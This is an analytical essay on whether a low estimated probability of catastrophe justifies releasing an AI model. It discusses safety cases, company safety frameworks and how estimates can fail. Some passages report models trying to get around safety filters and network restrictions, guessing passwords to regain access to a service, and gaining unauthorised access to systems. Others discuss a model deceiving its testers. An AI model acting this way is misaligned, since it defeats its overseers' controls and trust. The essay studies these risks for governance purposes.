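# Whether a low estimated probability of catastrophe justifies deploying an AI system

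## The argument from a low probability to a decision to deploy

The companies that build the most capable AI systems decide whether to deploy each one. They consider some very large-scale harms, such as the possibility that a model might help a terrorist group make a biological weapon or might escape the control of the people who run it. Nobody can show that the chance of such an outcome is zero, so a developer that releases a model does so because it judges the chance to be low enough. The low-probability argument is the step from that judgment to the release. People both inside and outside the industry dispute it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reports such doubts at two of the leading developers. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, which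 summarises the Axios report, adds that some researchers think their companies may have to restrict access to the most capable systems, while others question whether training should continue before better safety methods exist.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a small-scale version of the choice. A passenger is riding in a taxi with two close family members when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would decline, since the jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

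Häggström compares the driver with the head of OpenAI deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was unreleased when he wrote, and notes three differences. The passenger knows the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable probability for the release of a new model. The stakes are far larger, with eight billion lives at risk instead of the four in the taxi. And the driver asks the people in the car, while the company has asked almost none of the people it may endanger. Häggström thinks each difference obliges the developer to show more restraint than the driver. This is easy to follow for the unknown odds and the missing consent, but less obvious for the stakes, because the benefits grow too. A product useful to millions of people is worth much more than five minutes. Häggström grants this, but replies that in both cases the possible harm exceeds the hoped-for good by many orders of magnitude.

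He does not conclude that every risk is forbidden. If the driver proposed a manoeuvre with a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of killing everyone, he would not object, because crossing a street is far more dangerous. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) similarly point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that any developer that releases a model accepts some risk, such as a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with its help. A rule against all risk would forbid nearly everything, so some level of risk must be acceptable, and a developer who claims to be below that level could be right.

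### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. *The estimate.* The developer estimates the probability that releasing this model will cause a catastrophe, and arrives at p.
2. *Reliance.* The estimate is sound enough to act on.
3. *The limit.* p is below the acceptable level for a harm of that size.
4. *Permission.* A developer may impose on other people any risk below the acceptable level.

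Therefore the developer may release the model.

Few statements of the argument contain all of its parts. The clearest is *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which adapts to AI a practice from older safety-critical industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. As the report defines it, the case must show that the estimated probability of the system causing a catastrophe during its period of use is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%. This definition covers the estimate and the limit. Most of the report is about reliance, meaning what kinds of evidence could support such an estimate. It addresses permission only indirectly, by having an outside evaluator, such as a regulator, assess the developer's case.

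Ordinary risk management works in much the same way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a standard sequence in which an organisation sets its risk criteria, analyses how likely and how severe the harm is, and compares the result with the criteria. The organisation can release the system if the risk is acceptable; if the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

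The conclusion needs all four premises. Without an estimate, there is nothing to compare with the limit. Without reliance, a figure based on an afternoon's thought would justify a release as well as one based on a year of testing. The limit is necessary because whether a probability counts as low depends on the outcome. A 0.01% chance that a flight leaves late is trivial, but a 0.01% chance that it crashes would mean ten crashes in every hundred thousand flights. Permission is also necessary, just as a surgeon has to ask before operating even when she knows that the operation is safer than many risks the patient happily takes.

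If a premise fails, the release could still be right, because the developer may have another argument for it, perhaps that the benefits are great enough to justify a risk above the usual limit. The argument's conclusion is also only that releasing the model is permissible, and it could still be wiser to wait.

The premise about the estimate is empirical, since it concerns what will happen if the model is deployed, while the premise about reliance is epistemic, since it concerns whether the evidence is good enough to support a decision of this weight. An estimate can be correct even though the evidence for it was too weak to act on. Häggström gives an example from the Manhattan Project. Before the first nuclear test, some uncertainty remained over whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The physicists thought this very unlikely, and three of them looked into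 it more closely. In a report dated 1946, after the test had taken place in July 1945, they reached the same reassuring answer but added that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experimental foundations made further work highly desirable. Physicists now know that ignition was impossible, so the low estimate was right, but Häggström objects that the people in charge did not know this when they went ahead with the test.

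Setting the limit requires a value judgment. Measuring a model can't establish how much risk of mass death is tolerable, and a risk isn't acceptable just because it is small. The benefits of a release also bear on where to set the limit. Koessler and her co-authors count only harm as part of a risk, but treat benefits as a key consideration in choosing what level of risk to accept.

Permission depends on who has the authority to decide that other people will bear the risk. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set limits, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation the regulator, not the individual company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. That settles who sets the limit, but not whether a company that stays within it owes anything further to the people it exposes to the risk.

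One could define the limit to include permission. A risk acceptance criterion is any rule for deciding when a risk may be taken, and Koessler and her co-authors list the consent of the people affected as one such criterion. If "acceptable" meant "accepted by those exposed", a developer would need no separate permission, but it could no longer establish that a risk was acceptable by pointing to a number. Since developers and regulators usually do mean a number or a level, it is clearer to keep the limit and permission separate. Koessler and colleagues want a numerical limit to inform decisions without determining them, mainly because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable, and they would give it more weight if the estimates improved. Better estimates would not answer the separate objection that nobody asked the public.

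### What the words mean

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A 1% chance of a pandemic is a much greater risk than a 1% chance of a broken window, which is why Clymer and colleagues recommend lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes.

*Catastrophe* means harm on a very large scale, but writers on AI set very different thresholds for it. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes a study he co-authored on major AI-enabled terrorism, which counts any incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Those figures come from the definitions of a critical incident or risk in certain AI laws. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at more than a million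 deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, with comparable levels for damage to things like democratic institutions. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider only permanent outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and lasting loss of human control over the future. They stress that evidence for severe disruption is not yet evidence for any of these. Human extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as an incident with 50 deaths, so a probability of "catastrophe" means little unless the speaker says how large a harm it refers to.

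*Deployment* means putting a model to use, whether publicly or inside the company that built it. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make those decisions. A developer that applies the low-probability argument only at public release may therefore already have been running the risk for months.

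*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of users, and limits on who gets access. *Inherent risk* is the risk before any safeguards are applied.

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, above which an activity may not go ahead as it stands. Koessler and colleagues give an example in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to do a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards, for instance the ability to give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. Abilities are easier to test than risks, but they are only a proxy for risk, since the danger also depends on how many people would misuse the model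 and how well society can defend itself.

Companies do not always distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for what were, on this definition, capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer whose "risk thresholds" depend on how much a model would help someone carry out a threat scenario, with no probability attached. When a developer uses such thresholds, the argument includes no p, and someone still has to explain why a model below the capability threshold, or above it with safeguards, carries an acceptably low risk.

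### Three probabilities

The p in the argument is the probability that *this release* causes a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues count a system as the cause of a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. They also define the probability over a deployment window, the period in which the system is in use before a regulator would have to reassess it.

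Whether a probability of catastrophe is low depends a good deal on the period it covers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to limit each leading company to a set level of existential risk, for example 1% a month. If that monthly rate holds for a year, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−0.12</sup>, or about 11%. Two people who estimate the risk at 1% and 11% may therefore hold the same view, if the first means a month and the second means a year.

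A quite different quantity is the probability that *any AI system* causes a catastrophe by some date. In its most extreme form people in the field call it p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes p(doom) as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation, and the outcomes that count as doom vary from speaker to speaker. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks it into steps:

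p(doom) = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)p<sub>4</sub>

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and p<sub>2</sub> is the chance that it then takes over. A takeover can end in extinction or permanent disempowerment by two routes. The chance of the first route is p<sub>3</sub>, and the chance of the second, if the first has not occurred, is p<sub>4</sub>. The calculation needs a time horizon. The formula has no term for a particular model or company's decision.

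Estimates of this quantity vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers put the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or something similarly permanent anywhere from 0% to 100%. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that seemingly precise claims about catastrophe deserve suspicion until someone has examined the pathways and assumptions behind them. The essay targets alarming claims, but its advice applies just as well to a reassuring 0.01%. The developer has an advantage over the forecaster because it can test the actual model.

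The probability of an AI catastrophe this century and the amount a single release adds to it are different figures, and an estimate of one cannot replace an estimate of the other. Someone who puts the probability for the century at 10% can consistently think that next month's release adds almost nothing to it. A developer who shows that one release is very safe has established little about the total risk, because many releases by many companies contribute to it.

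The probability *given that the safeguards work* is easy to mistake for the p the argument needs. Suppose a release has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe if its safeguards hold and a 5% chance if they fail, and suppose they have a 10% chance of failing. (These figures are only for illustration.) The overall probability is then

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.51%,

which is about fifty times the figure for working safeguards. Against a limit of 0.1%, a developer who quoted the 0.01% would pass and one who did the sum would not. Residual risk, properly understood, is the 0.51%, because it includes the chance that the safeguards fail.

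Expert estimates show how much the condition can matter. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts, over several anonymous rounds, to rate 24 AI risks for the period from late 2025 to late 2030, with each expert rating only the risks within their expertise. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome was 21.5% if organisations and governments carried on as usual and 12% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Both figures concern AI in general, and the lower one assumes only that people make these efforts, not that the efforts succeed. Saeri and colleagues warn that the averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

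### A running example

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model to the public. Its safety team puts the probability that the release causes a catastrophe at 0.01%. One outside expert, who has seen the same evidence, puts it at 1%, and another puts it at 20%. All three numbers are invented for illustration.

We assume that all three are estimating the probability of the same catastrophe, so that their estimates really disagree. The catastrophe would kill more than a million people within a year of the model's release, and would have been unlikely without this model. Each estimate assumes the current safeguards and includes the chance that they fail. If the second expert had been estimating the risk from AI in general over the coming decades, her 20% would not have contradicted the developer's 0.01%.

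As it is, the second expert's estimate is two thousand times the developer's. If everyone accepted as the limit the 0.1% that Clymer and his co-authors use as an illustration, the developer's estimate would be a tenth of the limit, the first expert's ten times the limit, and the second's two hundred times. Whether the developer deploys the model would then depend entirely on whose estimate the decision followed. How to combine such estimates, if they should be combined at all, is a separate problem.

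The experts could also come to accept the 0.01% estimate and still object. The first might think the limit for a million deaths should be one in a million, which would make the developer's own estimate a hundred times too high. The second might accept both the estimate and the limit but deny that a private company is entitled to make this decision for everyone else.

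## How AI companies judge that a model's risk is low

Real companies more often describe a model's risk as "low" or "very low" than give a figure like the 0.01% in the running example. They list the ways the model could cause a catastrophe, test whether it has the necessary abilities, add safeguards, and then judge the risk that remains. They set out this procedure in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

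Anthropic has published much of the reasoning behind its ratings, which makes its decisions the easiest to follow. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The company chose not to include a death toll in the definition.

### From threat scenario to sign-off

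A company first decides which catastrophes to look for. Version 3.0 covers four kinds of threat:

- known chemical and biological weapons, which a model might help someone with only an undergraduate science degree to make and use;
- novel weapons of the same kind, which a model might help a skilled team to develop;
- sabotage by an AI system with wide access to sensitive assets, most likely inside an AI company;
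- automated research that moves so fast that other threats arrive before anyone is ready for them.

Other companies list different risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, compares twelve companies' frameworks. Google DeepMind tracks harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Meta describes specific scenarios, such as a model breaking into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. Cohere leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers research into the likelihood of these harms still immature. If a company leaves a risk off its list, nobody estimates it, and none of the twelve had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

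The company then sets a capability threshold for each threat. Under Version 3.0, a model met the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause harm far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic rewrote this threshold in May 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the model must be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and the harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Both versions describe an ability without mentioning the chance that anyone would use it.

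A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if AI could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubled progress would mean two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. These figures measure the speed of research. Estimating a probability of catastrophe from them would require assumptions about what the faster research leads to.

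The next step is to run evaluations, which test whether the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the technical report released with the model in July, gives the results for biological weapons. On two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable, the model scored 0.802 and 0.872. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.59, while experts averaged 0.221. It also designed DNA fragments that evaded at least one screening method for 7 of 10 pathogens, short of the 10 out of 10 at which Anthropic's lowest level of concern begins. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, and treated it as though it had.

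Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about novel weapons, although the test scores were again high. Opus 5 did better on average than three-quarters of 57 human specialists at predicting and designing RNA sequences. But Anthropic had also run a more open-ended experiment that gave a model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind one target but not a nearly identical one. Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, at different settings. It delivered 17 unranked designs on one attempt and nothing on the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic took this as evidence that Opus 5 could not replace a scarce expert. The experiment does test sustained work, which short automated tests miss. Still, three runs of one task are weak evidence for such an important conclusion. Expert testing and human trials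 might have added to that evidence, but Anthropic did not commission them because it judged Opus 5 no more capable than Mythos 5.

The company then applies safeguards, which for known weapons include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. With these in place, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe in this category "low but still not negligible".

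This judgment of residual risk is where a probability would enter, and the word "low" takes its place. A rough calculation would multiply three quantities:

expected catastrophes per year = serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards × added chance of success with the model's help

As an invented example, suppose a model's help adds one percentage point to an attacker's chance of causing a catastrophe. An analyst who expects 20 attempts a year, 5% of which get past the safeguards, would expect the model's help to cause 20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01 catastrophes that year. When this number is small, it is close to the probability of a catastrophe, so the analyst would put the risk at about 1%. Another analyst who expects 2 attempts, 0.5% of which get past the safeguards, would put it at about 0.01%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, even though they agree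 on everything a capability test could measure.

The last step is sign-off. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report on all the models it has released publicly and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. Separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Outside review is required only when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes. Risk Reports appear every three to six months. When a model is released between reports,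 its system card explains how the model changes the previous assessment.

### Anthropic's misalignment ratings

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, used almost the same words.

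Anthropic kept the rating "very low" for later models even as it judged the risk to be rising. It rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it thought tolerable at that level of ability but not for more capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 likewise rated the risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. "Very low" evidently covers a range, and outsiders cannot tell how wide it is or how far the risk has moved within it. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of another system card, which gave the risk as "low" where the main text had "very low". The error was minor, but people who read only the summary had no figure to check the word against.

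In July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 "very low", mostly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating. Opus 5 was no more capable overall, its tendencies were no more worrying, and its ability to act covertly gave Anthropic no reason to be less confident than before. The company concluded that the risk had not risen. This kind of argument depends on the earlier rating being correct.

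Anthropic also had direct evidence from monitoring its own staff's use of Opus 5. It found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. In one case, an early version of the model accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Such attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the company believes the model was only trying to finish the user's task.

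That percentage happens to match the developer's estimate in the running example, but it measures how often a type of behaviour occurs, not the probability of a catastrophe. That probability could be far lower, since almost all of these acts do no harm. It could also be higher, because a widely used model produces so many outputs that even very rare behaviour will occur often.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models had by then gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's view that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, issued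 on 1 September, again gave the risk as "low" and attributed the change to increased uncertainty after the incidents.

The Next Web interprets this as a response to uncertainty, not to new evidence, but the incidents were new evidence, if only about how far the company could trust its earlier arguments. In the low-probability argument, the estimate is separate from whether it is sound enough to act on, while here one word covers both. Combining them is defensible, because a probability that allows for mistakes in one's own reasoning should rise when that reasoning looks less reliable, just as residual risk includes the chance that safeguards fail. Readers still need to know whether the model became more dangerous or the company became less confident in its reasoning, because further investigation may restore lost confidence, whereas a more dangerous model needs better safeguards.

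The blog rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that in the same report Anthropic also revised its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had previously missed. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because the best tests had become too easy to distinguish one model from another. Anthropic had already acknowledged this problem for Opus 5, which beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the research tasks. Anthropic therefore relied on its staff's experience that the model was not close to replacing them, and on internal measures of the pace of research.

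These ratings cover only Anthropic's own models. The misalignment rating also excludes deliberate misuse, which the company assesses separately. A low rating therefore doesn't show that the risk from AI as a whole is low. Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to further analysis if it finds the industry-wide risk high and still decides to go ahead.

### What replaced the pledge to pause

Anthropic released Opus 5 with a risk rating of "very low" and later released Fable 5.1 with a rating of "low". Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy does not name a rating at which a release must stop. Earlier versions came closer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards "will keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy did not attach a probability to "acceptable", but it made release depend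 on a limit, regardless of what other companies were doing.

Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment because of what it calls a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic has therefore separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations:

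- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

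"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic says Opus 5 has not crossed. Neither promise applies in the situation that most worries outsiders, where several companies are closely matched and some are careless. Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it can still choose to pause, but it has not committed to doing so.

The writer thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI defends the policy with reservations, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. They can both be right, because a promise that Anthropic would have broken under pressure was worth less than it appeared, but the people who believed it still lost something.

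The revision also gives Anthropic a second way to justify releasing a model. Under the old policy, it could argue that the risk was below an acceptable level. It can now also argue that holding the model back would not make the world safer, which is an appeal to marginal risk. If this argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report themselves. Anthropic has also promised to say when it considers its models a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

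### How a safety case is built

Version 3.0 recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that their models will not cause catastrophic harm, which is close to the idea of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. To build a safety case, engineers first identify hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then state a main claim, such as that a reactor is acceptably safe to run at a certain site, and break it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. At every level they must explain why the evidence supports the claim, often in a diagram that shows how the parts depend on one another. They begin this work at the start of development and update the case until the system goes out of service.

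Safety cases for AI generally argue that the model is unable to cause a particular harm, that safeguards would stop it, that the model is unlikely to try, or some combination of these. Anthropic's assessment of sabotage has a similar structure. The first claim in its February *Risk Report* (2026) concerns what to expect before any testing, based on experience with earlier models and on what training rewards. The second is that tests found no dangerous, coherent goals of the model's own. Anthropic makes both claims about Opus 4.6 and adds that the model is unable to undermine those tests, partly because it is unreliable at complex tasks.

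The second claim depends on the third, because a model that could deceive its testers might produce good test results whatever its goals were. If the third claim is false, much of the evidence for the second no longer supports it. The third claim also gets harder to defend as models become more reliable.

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Their main objection is that AI developers mostly examine a finished model and declare it safe to deploy because they can't find a problem. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to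 the claim. If AI developers leave out what makes safety cases work in nuclear power or aviation, the success of safety cases in those industries is no reason to trust them in AI.

The last point is strong, since proponents such as Clymer and colleagues introduce safety cases partly by citing their use in other industries. But it doesn't show that any particular model is unsafe, and Feakins and colleagues accept that the tests behind AI safety cases are often rigorous. The complaint about timing also applies to some developers more than others. Anthropic's sabotage assessment covers how the company trained its models, and the process errors it reported for Mythos Preview are the sort of evidence that a traditional safety engineer would want to see. But a developer whose case consists only of tests on the finished model has little evidence left once the model exceeds the level those tests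 can measure.

### How the frameworks compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, grades the twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area. Scores on each criterion run from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency.

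| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

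The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion. It would still score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risks, the category that includes setting an acceptable level of risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. None published probabilities for its threat scenarios.

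SaferAI scores Meta just above Google DeepMind because Meta commits more explicitly to working out how each harm could come about and to monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind covers more kinds of risk but often leaves itself discretion over what to do. Another project, AI Lab Watch, considers more than the frameworks and gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's scores measure what companies have promised in one document, so a careful company that writes little will score badly, and a company can score well and then break its promises. SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company that finished third with 24%, write its framework, so that result calls for some caution. Anthropic's score applies to Version 2.2 of its policy and does not cover the policy under which it released Opus 5.

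### Why the companies avoid numbers

Nobody knows how to calculate the probability of a catastrophe reliably. Cohere has complained that the research is immature, and Koessler and colleagues also consider current estimates too unreliable to settle decisions alone. Even whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can depend on opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

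Anthropic has further reasons for not fixing its tests and safeguards in advance. It found that tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. It considers a fixed list of safeguards too rigid for future models. It admits that a drawback of this flexibility is that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Anthropic also publishes only some of its measurements of how much AI speeds up its research, for competitive reasons.

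These are good reasons for not committing to a particular test years ahead, but much weaker reasons for withholding a rough estimate of the risk at the time of release. Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the ratings it gives its models only rank risks, with "low" above "very low", and do not give the size of either. The SaferAI researchers point out that a company without a stated limit still implies one through the safeguards it considers sufficient, and that outsiders find it much harder to criticise a limit they cannot see or to notice when it is loosened.

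A company that can't defend a single figure could publish a range. If a developer estimated the risk of a release at between 0.01% and 1%, readers could see that the evidence did not settle whether the model met the illustrative limit of 0.1%. They could not see this if the developer only called the risk "low".

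## How a low estimate can be wrong

A range such as 0.01% to 1% allows for the uncertainty a developer has noticed, but not for a mistake in the reasoning that produced the range. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that when a calculated probability is very small, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the calculated risk. Its main example is the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, but the argument applies to smaller catastrophes too.

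### The chance that the argument is flawed

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Ord and his co-authors suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. This gives

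P(X) = 10<sup>-9</sup> × 0.999 + 10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-3</sup> ≈ 10<sup>-6</sup>,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the likeliest explanation would be a flaw in the argument.

Very low figures are therefore hard to take at face value. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist told a conference in Oxford that the probability of a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10<sup>-40</sup>. The collider may well be that safe, but the chance of an overlooked error in anyone's reasoning is much too large to justify that degree of confidence.

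Error rates in published research suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. These figures come from other fields, so they give only a rough idea of how often a safety argument fails.

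An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory, because physicists in his day did not know that radioactive decay heats the planet. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 after a calculation error in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Longer arguments have more steps that can go wrong. A safety analysis for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, took about 30 steps to reach a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

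That accelerator's safety argument did contain a flaw, but a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the activity is dangerous. The argument relied on natural collisions in space never having destroyed the Earth or the Moon. After the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody would be left to observe the Earth's destruction. When they corrected for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure.

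The result therefore depends heavily on P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and his co-authors admit is the hardest quantity to estimate. A reasonable starting point is the probability one would have assigned without the argument. For dropping a pencil, that probability gives no cause for concern, because no plausible mechanism connects a dropped pencil to the end of the world, and refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Ord and his co-authors give this answer to the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything. For powerful AI models, by contrast, the developers themselves have listed ways a catastrophe could happen.

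In the running example, where the catastrophe would kill more than a million people, the developer's 0.01% is much larger than one in a billion, and small doubts hardly move it. With the same two 1 in 1,000 figures as before, it rises only to about 0.0101%. Suppose instead that the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and that the chance of catastrophe would then be 1%. The probability becomes

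0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 0.11%,

which is just over the illustrative limit of 0.1%. The developer could pass or fail depending on how reliable its reasoning is, even if nobody can point to an error.

Doubt can also lower an estimate. If the second expert's argument for 20% had an even chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case were only 0.01%, her figure would fall to about 10%. Uncertainty raises very low estimates because they can't fall much further.

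The figures for the argument's reliability are guesses, but discarding them amounts to assuming that the argument cannot be wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough expert judgments are unavoidable when a decision has to be made. It gives the example of the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger*'s last flight, who also had no large statistical trials to draw on. Ord and his co-authors apply their method to their own argument as well. Even with a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about one in ten million.

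### What testing can establish

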